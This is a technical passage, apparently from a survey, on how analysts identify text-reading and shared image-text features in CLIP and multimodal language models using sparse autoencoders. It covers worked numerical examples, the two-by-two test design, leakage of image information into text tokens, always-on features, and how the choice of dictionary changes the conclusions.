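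Separate heads also don't guarantee separate features. One head could recognise a spider and another the word "spider", and both could add to the same direction in the embedding. An analyst has to test a feature directly to learn what it responds to.

### Scores for finding text-reading features

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse dictionary with a separate encoder for each attention head. Some features fired on similar-looking images of one kind of object, such as Siamese cats. Others fired on images that had nothing in common except similar text, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

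One of their two scores for telling these apart is clarity, the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a feature. Text-reading features should have low clarity because their images look different from one another. But the text-reading feature in the dog example is an exception, since most of the photographs that activate it show dogs. Clarity works best for words that appear in many kinds of picture, and worst for words that usually appear beside the things they name.

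The other score measures how much a feature depends on patches with text. Suppose that a head pays attention $a_j$ to patch $j$, and that the information from this patch matches the feature with strength $g_j$. The patch's attribution is

$$A_j = a_j\left(g_j - \sum_k a_k g_k\right).$$

It is positive if the patch matches the feature better than the attention-weighted average does. After setting negative attributions to zero, let $T$ be the average over patches with text and $O$ the average over the other patches. The normalised text attribution score is

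$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{T}{T + O}.$$

For example, suppose an image has only three patches, which show the word "dog", a dog and some grass. The head's attention to them is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their matches with the feature are 4, 3 and 0. The attention-weighted average of the matches is 2.9, so the attributions are 0.55, 0.03 and −0.58. This gives $T = 0.55$, $O = 0.015$ and a score of 0.97.

The feature appears to respond only to text, although the dog supplies 0.9 of its total activation of 2.9, or 31%. The dog's match of 3 is barely above the average, so the formula gives it almost no weight. A high score therefore shows that the text matters most in that image, but not that the feature would be inactive for a dog without a label.

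In the late layers, heads whose features had low clarity tended to have high text attribution. Diverting the attention of the heads selected by text attribution raised average accuracy on RTA-100 from 55.1% to 70.8% across five CLIP models. This supports the choice of heads, but it doesn't confirm the label of any single feature, because each head has many features.

Two other studies link SAE features directly to errors caused by writing in images. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained SAEs on the final class token of several CLIP models and looked for features that contributed unusually strongly to confident misclassifications. They found more than 220 such cases, and writing in images was one of the four recurring causes. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that adjusting SAE features can defend against typographic attacks.

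### The two-by-two design

A more direct test varies the object and the word separately. The analyst shows the model images with neither, with only the word, with only the object, and with both. These are invented firing rates for four kinds of feature, together with their rates on ordinary dog photographs, 30% of which contain the word:

| Feature | Neither | Word only | Object only | Both | Ordinary dog photographs |
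|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the word | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Needs word and object | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Recognises the object | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Responds to either | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

For the text-reading feature, adding the word to an image without a dog raises the firing rate by 0.89, while adding a dog to an image without the word raises it by only 0.03. Ordinary photographs obscure this difference because they mix images of the object alone with images that contain both the object and the word. They also can't distinguish the first feature from the second, or the third from the fourth.

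The design works best when all the conditions are made from the same photographs. The analyst can start with text-free pictures of dogs and of similar scenes without dogs, then make two versions of each, one with the word on a label and one with a blank label. The labels should be the same size, so that the label itself can't explain a difference between the versions.

A modest number of images is enough to identify a text-reading feature. If the feature fires on four of 100 object-only images, the 95% confidence interval for its firing rate on such images is roughly 1% to 10%, far below the 85% rate for the feature that recognises dogs.

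### What the simpler controls miss

Analysts who can't create all four conditions often try to remove text from an existing image set. The easiest way is to run text-recognition software and exclude every image in which it finds words. In the example, this would lower the text-reading feature's rate on dog photographs from 30% to 4%. But the software can miss small, blurred or decorative text. If it missed the word in six of the 30 photographs, the rate would be 11%, which might look like a weak response to dogs. Excluding images also changes the sample, since pictures with writing are more likely to show shops, products and streets.

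In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) painted over the text in first-person images containing signs, labels and screens, to remove the words while keeping the rest of the photograph. They then compared the model's activations on each original and its edited copy. However, the edit can remove more than the letters. If it erases a whole road sign, a feature for road signs will stop firing even if it never responded to the words.

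The analyst can avoid this by replacing the word, labelling a dog "cat" and a cat "dog", and checking whether the feature responds to the animal or the label. However, any writing can interfere with object recognition. In the experiment by Materzyńska and colleagues, an unrelated string lowered CLIP's accuracy from 56.7% to 33.0%, so a feature that does recognise dogs may also fire less often on labelled dogs.

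The sparsity step can add to this effect. Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps two features per image, and a dog photograph gives the dog feature a score of 1.0 and the grass feature 0.8. Adding a written "cat" label gives a feature for that word a score of 2.0 and a feature for writing in general 1.5. The dictionary keeps these two instead, so the dog feature's activation falls to zero although its score hasn't changed. The analyst should therefore also check the scores from before the sparsity step.

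Nonsense words such as "vfnpcd" reveal features that respond to any writing. They can't distinguish a feature that responds only to the written word "dog" from a feature for the animal, because neither fires on nonsense. Similarly spelled words and synonyms are more informative here. A feature that fires on "dig" and "fog" but not on "puppy" responds to spelling, while one that fires on "puppy" and "hound" but not on "fog" responds to something closer to meaning.

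Testing words in other scripts also helps to separate meaning from letter shapes. If a feature fires on images of the written words "dog", "собака" and "犬", it can't depend on the shape of one word, though it may still not fire on a picture of an actual dog. If the feature doesn't fire on a word, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to read that script. The analyst needs to check this separately, for example by asking a multimodal language model to transcribe the word.

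A control developed for one alphabet may also fail for another. When Materzyńska and colleagues used the forget-to-spell projection to generate images from nonsense prompts, the images still contained text-like textures, which looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet.

### Text-reading features in multimodal language models

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* reports a search for text-reading features in PaliGemma 2, a multimodal language model with the same general design as LLaVA. The researchers compared the fraction of tokens on which each feature fired in two sets of inputs. One set had questions such as "what does the sign say?" about images with legible text, and the other had general questions about images. They kept features whose firing frequency was at least 0.05 higher on the first set and whose odds of firing were at least three times as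 high.

A feature that rises from 0.02 to 0.08 passes, because the difference is 0.06 and the odds ratio is (0.08 / 0.92) / (0.02 / 0.98) = 4.3. One that rises from 0.30 to 0.36 has the same difference but an odds ratio of only 1.3, so it fails.

Some features might pass only because they respond to words such as "sign" in the question. To exclude them, the researchers replaced the questions with neutral requests to describe the image and kept only features that still fired. They also required each feature to respond to images and to have a direction that multimodal training had substantially changed. These filters left 1,070 features.

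For each of five top features, the researchers then removed the feature's direction at every layer, but only at the positions of text tokens. Accuracy on the matching category of OCRBench, a test of text reading, fell by 10 to 28 percentage points, with an average of 16.9. Accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.6 points.

The neutral requests don't rule out every explanation other than text, because the images stay the same. A feature for shopfronts or screens could fire more often on images with legible text and keep firing when the question changes. Painting over the text and measuring again would reveal such a feature. The OCRBench categories, such as digits and irregular text, also concern reading in general, so the results don't show whether any feature responds to one particular word.

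These results come only from PaliGemma 2. Naghashyar and colleagues did not run the text-reading experiments on the study's other two models, LLaVA-MORE and InternVL3.5. They used the neutral-question method in LLaVA-MORE to study spatial relations.

Steinberg and Gal looked for text-reading directions without an SAE. For each image, they subtracted the model's activations with the text painted over from its activations on the original, then found the main directions in which these differences varied. Removing these directions from the model's activations reduced accuracy on questions about text by up to 69.6 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-4B and 75.3 in InternVL3.5-4B.

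The side effects differed between models. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing five directions from each of three middle layers raised accuracy on a counting test from 91.4% to 95.7% and lowered it on a test of spatial relations from 81.5% to 79.5%. In InternVL3.5-4B, removing one direction from an early layer lowered spatial accuracy from 69.2% to 25.0%. Comparing an original image with a painted-over one can thus yield directions that the model also needs for other visual tasks. An ablation that stops a model from reading is weak evidence of a text-reading feature unless the model can still do those tasks.

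Interventions in the image network had smaller effects in multimodal language models than in CLIP. When Liu and colleagues disabled text-reading heads in the image networks of Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5, average accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by at most 1.7 points. Their interventions in CLIP had raised accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 23 points. One possible reason is that these language models receive all the image patches, so the text can reach them by more routes than a single class token.

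### What reading shows about a shared concept

Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a text-reading feature is multimodal. Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's neurons to human ones like the Oprah Winfrey neuron, and treat the response to a written name as part of what makes a neuron multimodal. Reading words in images requires a substantial connection between images and language, because the model has to recognise the same word in different fonts, sizes and colours. A feature that fires both on pictures of the word "dog" and on the typed word links the two modalities.

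A feature can respond to both the typed word "dog" and an image of that word without representing what a dog looks like. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that the attention heads Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL use to transcribe text overlap with those they use to retrieve and copy information. If a model copies the word "dog" from an image into its language processing, an ordinary text feature for dogs could fire as if the user had typed the word. However, the overlap is not settled. Steinberg and Gal cite earlier work that found text-reading heads to be distinct from general retrieval heads.

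Whether the feature is shared therefore depends on its label. It is shared if the label is "the written word 'dog'", but the evidence doesn't support the label "dogs". At the firing rates above, a monitor using this text-reading feature would detect 90% of images that contain just the word but only 4% of unlabelled photographs of dogs. Such a feature could be useful for finding malicious instructions hidden in a screenshot but nearly useless for finding photographs of a dangerous object.

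The feature that responds to either the word or the object is a better candidate for a shared visual concept because it fires on 80% of the object-only images. Its response to pictures of the word adds little evidence. Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that CLIP confuses objects with their names because products and signs often show the two together. An image network could learn this association from pictures alone, so the analyst still has to compare the feature's response to unlabelled objects with its response to actual text inputs.

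## Text tokens that have seen the image, and features that are always on

In a dual encoder, the text network never receives the image. But in a multimodal language model, the image usually comes before the text, and attention layers let each position take in information from earlier positions. If a user shows the model a dog and asks "What is this?", the activation on the word "this" may contain information about the dog, and a feature that responds only to dogs in pictures can then fire on text.

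Suppose such a feature fires on the patches of 80% of dog photographs, on 70% of the captions that follow dog photographs, regardless of their content, and on 1% of sentences about dogs when there is no image. If the analyst records text activations from captions that follow their images, the modality score by firing frequency is 0.80 / 1.50 = 0.53. If the analyst records them from text alone, the score is 0.80 / 0.81 = 0.99.

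Shuffling the captions may not expose the problem, because the result depends on when the analyst shuffles. Say the feature fires on 50 dog photographs out of 1,000 and on the 50 captions that follow them. If the analyst shuffles the recorded activations, the overlap falls from 50 pairs to two or three, as it would for a shared feature. If the analyst shuffles the captions first and then runs the model again, the overlap stays at 50, because whichever caption follows a dog photograph is still processed with that photograph in context.

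### Where the image information moves

Rajaram and colleagues looked for this transfer in LLaVA-NeXT, whose language model has 32 layers. They set the activations of all image tokens to zero, one layer at a time, and had GPT-4o mini rate the coherence of the description the model then wrote. Zeroing the image tokens severely reduced coherence in early layers but barely affected it after layer 12. They conclude that image information moves into the text tokens in the early and middle layers.

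However, a fluent description of the wrong animal would score well on coherence, so some image content may still move after layer 12. Two studies that measured content or task performance suggest that it does. *HiDrop* (2026) reports that discarding LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens in shallow or middle layers caused a catastrophic loss of performance, while discarding them beyond layer 24 caused almost none. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026), early removal had little effect on one-token answers, but captions kept improving in meaning the longer the image tokens remained.

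The first few layers seem to be the least affected. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) reports that models kept over 90% of their average performance when the image tokens skipped the first six layers, and that most of the transfer happens in intermediate layers. But text dictionaries also describe image vectors worst in early layers, at least in Gemma. Leakage is therefore most likely in the later layers, where an analyst would most expect to find shared features.

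In the human ratings described earlier, multimodal features became more common from layer 8 to layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT. The text examples came from image captions. If the captions followed their images when the researchers recorded the activations, leakage could account for part of the increase.

### What leaks depends on the question

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested which tokens carry the information that a model uses for its answer. They ran the same question with two different images, then copied activations from the second run into the first. If the copied tokens carry the relevant content, the answer should change to the one for the second image. The restoration score measures how far it does:

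$$R = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{first}}(\tilde{y})}{P_{\text{second}}(\tilde{y}) - P_{\text{first}}(\tilde{y})},$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is the correct answer for the second image. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.02 for a dog photograph and 0.92 for a cat photograph. If copying the text tokens from the cat run raises it to 0.47 in the dog run, the score is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5.

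In one experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B, they copied the text tokens at every layer and left the image tokens alone. The table gives the share of answers that then matched the second image, whose content was present only in the copied text tokens:

| Task | Simple coloured shapes | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
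| Say where an object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

For spatial relations, the model relied almost entirely on image content in the text tokens. It hardly used that content to name objects, so leakage is less of a concern for an analyst studying a dog feature. But when the prompt listed the possible answers, copying the text tokens did affect object naming at several layers. Testing for leakage only on simple drawings could mislead, since the model used a different route for photographs (last row). Salazar and colleagues replicated their key findings in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5.

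The text tokens may contain information about the object even when the restoration score is zero. A score of zero shows that the model didn't use such information for its answer, but a feature could still fire on it.

Salazar and colleagues analysed the last token of the prompt separately from the other text tokens. The model predicts its answer at this token, so the token must encode the object's identity even when the rest of the text does not. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) read SAE features at this token in LLaVA-1.6 to find those that indicate whether the model will decline a question. The last token is a sensible place to look for a decision, but an activation there reflects the image, the question and the answer options together, so it shouldn't count as a response to text.

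### Measuring text without the image

The simplest control is to present the text without an image. Another is to put the text before the image. In LLaVA and Qwen-VL, a token can attend only to earlier positions, so the image cannot affect text that precedes it. The analyst can verify this by changing the image, which should leave the text activations unchanged. However, the image patches can attend to the text in this order, so the image activations have to come from a separate run in which the image comes first. Putting the text first does not work as a control in PaliGemma 2, where image and prompt tokens attend to one another regardless of order.

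It is best to report three numbers for each feature: its activation on image patches, on text that follows an image, and on text alone. These invented firing rates show why. The middle column is for a neutral request, such as "Describe this", after a dog photograph:

| Feature | Dog photograph, patches | Neutral text after it | Dog sentence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dog feature | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
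| Image feature that leaks | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Fires only on text about a pictured dog | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

Sorting activations by token type would make the last feature look like a text feature, even though it never fires on text alone. The term "text-only" can hide this distinction. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* trains its "text-only" SAEs on text tokens from questions about images, with the images present. It uses these tokens partly because they reflect visual context.

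The same study measured how much its features depended on the image. For each feature, the researchers kept the text of 300 samples fixed and replaced the image with another from the same set, a plain grey one or random noise. These are the average changes in activation in PaliGemma 2:

| Features for | Another image | Grey image | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
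| Unsafe content | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Reading text | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

The researchers conclude that the features depend on image content, not just the prompt. The drops in activation support this but are modest. With an image of pure noise, the spatial features kept about 87% of their activation, so most of it didn't depend on what the picture showed. The figures are also averages over features, so a few features that depend strongly on the image could account for much of the change.

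Removing an image changes the position of the text after it. A word that used to follow 576 patches moves close to the start of the sequence, and a feature could stop firing for that reason alone. Replacing the image with a grey one of the same size keeps the text in the same position, as does leaving the real image in place and blocking the text tokens' attention to it.

Blocking attention is less reliable for identifying which route a model normally uses. When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route from the image to the last token, the model switched to the text tokens and still performed the task. An analyst could mistake this fallback for the usual route.

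### Features that fire on nearly everything

A feature that is active on almost every input passes several tests without representing any concept. Compare one that fires independently on 98% of images and 98% of captions with a dog feature that fires on 5% of images and on exactly their captions. Both have strength 1 whenever they are active:

| Measure | Always-on feature | Dog feature |
|---|---|---|
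| Modality score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raw co-activation | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Co-activation after shuffling captions | 0.96 | 0.0025 |
| Selectivity for dogs | about 1 | 40 |

The always-on feature has the same modality score and 19 times the raw co-activation. The problem is obvious from its firing frequency. Shuffling the pairs or measuring selectivity also exposes it, because the feature fires regardless of the caption or concept.

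In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla and colleagues trained CLIP dictionaries with an alignment penalty, a training term that rewards similar codes for an image and its caption. The penalty had almost no effect at weights below 0.0001. At weights above 0.001, training consistently produced features that fired on every input.

An always-on feature easily satisfies this penalty. Suppose an image code and a caption code each have length one and no active features in common, so their cosine is 0. Adding an always-on feature to both at strength 3 raises the cosine to 9 / 10 = 0.9, although the codes still share nothing specific to that image. Dhimoïla and colleagues therefore choose the largest penalty weight that lowers the share of variance explained by the SAE by less than 0.05. They saw no always-on features at that setting.

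A frequency cutoff can miss an always-on signal if the dictionary splits it across several features. Dhimoïla and colleagues found groups of one-modality features with nearly identical directions (average cosine above 0.9). No two features in a group fired together, but as a group they fired on about half of all inputs, which is almost every input of one modality. If ten features split such a signal equally, each would fire on only 5% of inputs and look selective. Adding up the frequencies of features with nearly the same direction would reveal the group.

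Always-on features can also rank highest in a search for task-specific features. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* trained an SAE from scratch on LLaVA-MORE and searched for spatial features by ranking its features by their odds ratio for spatial questions against general ones. The top ten all came from one early layer and fired on every sample in the spatial test. Removing them one at a time raised spatial accuracy by an average of 0.22 percentage points, whereas removing features from the paper's main method lowered it by an average of 10.11 points.

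The odds ratio fails here because it becomes infinite when a feature fires on every input in the target set. A feature that fires on all 1,000 spatial inputs and 990 of 1,000 general ones therefore ranks above one that fires on 900 spatial inputs and 10 general ones, which has an odds ratio of 891. The difference in firing frequency ranks them correctly, since it is 0.01 for the first feature and 0.89 for the second.

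In multimodal language models, the analyst also has to choose between counting tokens and counting whole inputs. Suppose a feature fires on each token independently with probability 1%. It will fire on at least one of an image's 576 patches 99.7% of the time, but on at least one token of a twelve-token caption only 11% of the time. If the analyst takes the maximum over patches, the feature will look always-on for images, even though it is inactive on 99% of patches.

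A feature that fires often can still be useful, because its strength may carry information. Suppose a feature has strength 8 on both members of the 4% of pairs that involve dogs, and strength 5 on everything else. Its raw co-activation is 26.6, and shuffling lowers this only to 26.2, but the correlation between its image and caption activations is 1. The best single feature that Hasanov and colleagues found for predicting refusals averaged 19.9 when the model declined and 4.5 when it answered. When a declined question was compared with an answered one, the feature was stronger on the declined question 99.8% of the time. A test that checks only whether a feature is active could miss a difference like this.

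### Prompt wording, format and position

If every image and text in an experiment comes with the same instruction, a feature for that instruction will fire on all of them and have a balanced score. If only the images come with it, the feature may look specific to images. Markers between conversation turns cause the same problem, and Salazar and colleagues left special tokens out of both their image and text groups.

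In the search for spatial features in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, only about 60% of the candidate features passed the neutral-question filter. The other 40% probably depended on the wording of the question.

Even that filter is lenient, because a feature needs to stay active on only one of five neutral prompts. A feature that fires at random on 10% of prompts would pass 41% of the time, and one that is always on would pass every time. The filter is therefore useful only alongside a check of how often the feature fires.

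Position can also mislead. If "Unanswerable" is always option D in a multiple-choice test, a feature that promotes the letter D will look like a feature for unanswerable questions. Hasanov and colleagues prevented this by randomizing the order of the options, so that D was the correct letter for about a quarter of both answerable and unanswerable questions. The equivalent for a matched concept set is to vary the template and the concept word's position in the sentence, using the same mix for every concept.

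## How the choice of dictionary changes the result

A dictionary is one of many possible descriptions of a model's activations. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well and still lead to opposite conclusions about whether a feature is shared.

In an invented example, $d$, $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Every dog photograph has the embedding $0.8d + 0.6u$, and every dog caption has the embedding $0.8d + 0.6v$. Dictionary A has three features, $d$, $u$ and $v$. Dictionary B has two features, the photograph embedding and the caption embedding.

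| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a dog photograph | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for a dog caption | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Modality scores | 0.5, 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Similarity of photograph and caption | 0.64, all from one shared feature | 0.64, all from two one-modality features |

The ratio $\rho$ compares the similarity that involves features active in both modalities with the similarity that comes from one-modality features alone. It is infinite for dictionary A and zero for dictionary B. An analyst using A would report a shared dog feature, while one using B would report a modality split, even though both studied the same model.

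Ordinary SAE training tends to favour dictionary B because it uses one active feature per input, compared with two for dictionary A, and has a total activation of 1, compared with 1.4 for A.

### Two causes of a modality split

One cause is the sparsity step. Papadimitriou and colleagues use it to explain why some features activate for only one modality even though their directions are almost neutral between the two. In the earlier example of the modality gap, dog photographs scored 0.8 and dog captions 0.5 against a cutoff of 0.6, so only the photographs activated the feature. Training can then reduce the error on captions by adding a second feature that has nearly the same decoder direction but an encoder that gives text higher scores.

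Lee and colleagues describe another cause, which is that the concept itself has different directions in the two modalities. Let $\phi_i$ be the direction of concept $i$ in images and $\psi_i$ its direction in text, for $n$ concepts, and let $s$ be the probability that a given concept is absent from an input. Their Corollary 1 concerns dictionaries with at least $2n$ features. As $s$ approaches 1, the following dictionary minimises the reconstruction error to leading order:

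$$D = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n,\; \psi_1, \dots, \psi_n,\; 0, \dots, 0).$$

When concepts are this rare, almost every input that contains any concept contains just one. A dictionary with that concept's exact direction in each modality rebuilds the input perfectly. If the two directions differ, a single feature halfway between them would leave some error. For the baseball features in CLIP, whose directions have a cosine of 0.58, that error would be the 21% calculated earlier.

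Their Theorem 1 describes what happens when the dictionary has fewer than $2n$ features, so that some directions have to share one. Call the $2n$ directions $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{2n}$, and let $w_i$ be the mean squared strength of direction $i$'s concept when it is present. The best dictionary sorts the directions into $m$ groups $A_1, \dots, A_m$, one for each feature, so as to maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_{\max}\Big(\sum_{i \in A_j} w_i\, \theta_i \theta_i^{\top}\Big),$$

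where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The matching eigenvector is the feature's decoder direction. For two directions of equal strength, it lies halfway between them, and the total error from merging them is one minus their cosine, which is simply their cosine distance.

A small dictionary merges the closest directions, even if they belong to different concepts. Suppose a dictionary has three features to represent four directions: dogs in images, dogs in text, wolves in images and wolves in text. If each animal's image and text directions have a cosine of 0.58, merging them adds an error of 0.42. If the image directions for dogs and wolves have a cosine of 0.8, merging those adds an error of only 0.2. The dictionary then has one image feature for both animals and a text feature for each, so images and text still have separate features, and the image feature is less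 specific.

If the sparsity step causes the split, the two features should have nearly the same decoder direction, and subtracting each modality's average embedding before training should remove much of the split. If the concept's image and text directions differ, the two features should remain separate after this subtraction. There is evidence for both causes. Some one-modality features in CLIP have nearly neutral directions, and many strongly correlated pairs of image and text features are far apart. Neither study measures how many splits each cause explains.

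### Matching pursuit

An ordinary SAE scores all its features at once. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, chooses them one at a time. *From Flat to Hierarchical* builds it into an SAE as follows:

1. Find the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the embedding.
2. Use that dot product as the feature's activation, and subtract the feature's contribution from the embedding.
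3. Repeat with what is left, until the code has the desired number of features.

This can correct for a modality gap that distorts the scores. In the dog example, suppose images have a marker direction $m$, the dog direction $d$ has a cosine of 0.3 with $m$, and text has a marker $t$ perpendicular to both $m$ and $d$. A photograph is $m + 0.5d$ and a caption is $t + 0.5d$, so their dot products with $d$ are 0.8 and 0.5, as before. Matching pursuit selects the marker first and subtracts the input's projection onto it. This leaves dot products with $d$ of 0.46 for the photograph and 0.50 for the caption, so the dog feature gets nearly the same activation in both.

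*From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes this kind of explanation as a hypothesis for its results on CLIP, where matching pursuit gave many more intermediate modality scores than ordinary SAEs. But these scores don't reflect how much each feature is used. In the plain matching-pursuit dictionary that Dhimoïla and colleagues trained on CLIP, one-modality features still accounted for three quarters of the similarity between images and captions.

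Matching pursuit reconstructed CLIP's embeddings better than TopK, explaining 86% of the variance with 20 active features, compared with 78%. However, its steps have to run in sequence, and it never revises an early choice. It can also learn near-duplicate features, because an extra copy of a heavily used feature helps to fit noise. The closest two directions in its dictionary had a cosine of 0.99, compared with 0.51 for TopK. *From Flat to Hierarchical* doesn't present the method as better in general, and warns that it may suit hierarchical concepts better than flat or entangled ones.

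### Rewarding agreement between image and caption

Dhimoïla and colleagues keep matching pursuit but add the alignment penalty described earlier to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta \cdot \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \cos\left(z_{\text{img},i},\, z_{\text{txt},i}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual loss, $b$ is the number of pairs in a training batch, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the opening example, the image and caption codes have a cosine of 0.64 in dictionary A and 0 in dictionary B. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so even a tiny $\beta$ makes A the better choice, provided each input may use two features.

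Dhimoïla and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated embeddings with known features to check that it doesn't create shared features that aren't in the data. They expressed the same data using two dictionaries, much like A and B. A parameter sets how close a concept's image and text directions are, and therefore which dictionary counts as the true one. The two directions were clearly different in one experiment and had a cosine of 0.999 in the other.

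They measured how far the learned directions were from the true ones (lower is better) and how well the activations of matched features agreed (higher is better):

| True directions for a concept | Training | Distance from true directions | Agreement of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Without penalty | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different | With penalty | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Nearly identical | Without penalty | 0.396 | 0.29 |
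| Nearly identical | With penalty | 0.184 | 0.52 |

The penalty made little difference when the true directions differed. When they were nearly identical, the SAE without it learned false one-modality features, and the penalty prevented much of this. All four dictionaries explained at least 99% of the variance, so the failure could not be detected from the reconstruction error. An agreement of 0.52 is still far from perfect, even though the SAEs had the correct number of features and sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

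Kaushik and colleagues use a different term, the group-sparse loss. For an image code $z$ and its caption's code $w$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}}(z, w) = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}.$$

The loss is 2 if the two codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 1.41 if both are (1, 0), so using the same feature lowers the loss. The full method also masks a random set of features for both members of a pair before the TopK step, so TopK selects from the same remaining features for each. The encoder first subtracts a learned offset specific to each modality, which could remove some of the score difference that causes splits at the sparsity step.

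Kaushik and colleagues tested whether image and text codes still matched by assigning each image to the class whose name had the most similar code. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 65.7% with an ordinary TopK dictionary, 84.2% with their full method, and 91.6% with CLIP's original embeddings. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the figures were 30.3%, 37.3% and 68.6%. Their method preserves more of the match than the TopK dictionary does, but it still loses almost half of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet's finer distinctions.

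They also showed how a split can mislead an analyst. They trained a classifier to recognise blonde hair from CLIP embeddings, then looked at the features that contributed most to it, naming each one after the word or phrase whose CLIP embedding was closest to the feature's direction. The names from the group-sparse dictionary included "blonde woman" and "young blonde", which suggest that the classifier may also rely on gender. The names from the ordinary dictionary included "cactus" and "heron". The closest phrase can be a poor name for a feature that represents something only in images.

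### What sharing a feature costs

Lee and colleagues argue that these training terms buy agreement at the price of reconstruction. They analyse a single concept whose image and text directions have a cosine of $c$, between 0 and 1. For a version of the alignment penalty, the best dictionary keeps two separate features as long as its weight is below

$$\lambda^* = \frac{2(1-c)}{1+c}.$$

Above this weight, it switches to a single feature halfway between the two directions. With $c = 0.58$, the switch happens at 0.53, and the reconstruction error jumps from 0 to 21%. The group-sparse loss has a similar switch, at 0.57 if the concept always has strength 1, and a second one at 1.26. Above the second, neither modality activates any feature, because the loss on the activations outweighs the benefit of reconstruction.

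Lee and colleagues analyse a version that multiplies the raw activations, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues first scale each code to length one. With scaled codes, the same reasoning gives a switch at $1 - c$, or 0.42 for a concept of strength 1. The trade-off therefore remains, but the exact threshold changes.

A more important limitation is that the analysis allows only one active feature per input. Dictionary A avoids the error by using two, one for what the modalities have in common and another for the rest. Kaushik and colleagues prove a related theorem. Suppose a completely split dictionary of $p$ features rebuilds $n$ image-text pairs with at most $K$ active features per input, and every pair has a similarity above some positive minimum. Then some dictionary of $p + n$ features rebuilds all the pairs with at most $K + 1$ active features per input, and every image's code in it overlaps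 with its caption's code.

Sharing features can therefore add an active feature instead of increasing the error. But the theorem is weak evidence for shared concepts, because it allows one new feature for every pair of photograph and caption, and a feature added for a single pair needn't represent a concept. With 2.8 million pairs, a dictionary of 8,192 features could grow to more than 2.8 million.

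### Two dictionaries, matched afterwards

Lee and colleagues' own remedy is the pair of separate, matched SAEs described earlier. Matching only renumbers the text features, so it cannot increase the reconstruction error. They compared the methods on CLIP, with the same total number of SAE parameters for each:

| Dictionary | Squared reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
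|---|---|---|---|
| One for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| The same, with alignment penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| The same, with group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

The group-sparse loss increased the reconstruction error by 17%, as expected from the theory. The alignment penalty had no useful effect here, but Lee and colleagues added it to a TopK dictionary, while Dhimoïla and colleagues combined it with matching pursuit, so this result doesn't test the method Dhimoïla and colleagues proposed.

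The advantage of separate dictionaries also shrinks in larger models. With the large version of OpenCLIP, the correct caption ranked first for 27.4% of images using separate dictionaries and 26.5% using a single ordinary dictionary, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. On ImageNet, separate dictionaries did clearly worse, at 42.4% compared with 50.9% for the single dictionary.

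With separate dictionaries for text and images, no feature can fire on both modalities. Every modality score is 0 or 1 by design and gives no information about the model, so "shared" has to describe a matched pair of features. If there are enough text features, the matching also gives every active image feature a partner, even if its concept never appears in text. For example, a feature for badly cropped photographs would get a partner. The analyst therefore needs to set a minimum correlation for a pair to count as shared.

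### Sparsity from the start

*Sparse CLIP* avoids a separate SAE by making CLIP's own embeddings sparse. It changes CLIP's usual training in two ways, adding a ReLU after the last layer so that no value can be negative, and greatly increasing the number of dimensions. The largest models have 55,296 dimensions and were trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. In one of these models, about 365 dimensions (0.66%) are active on a typical input.

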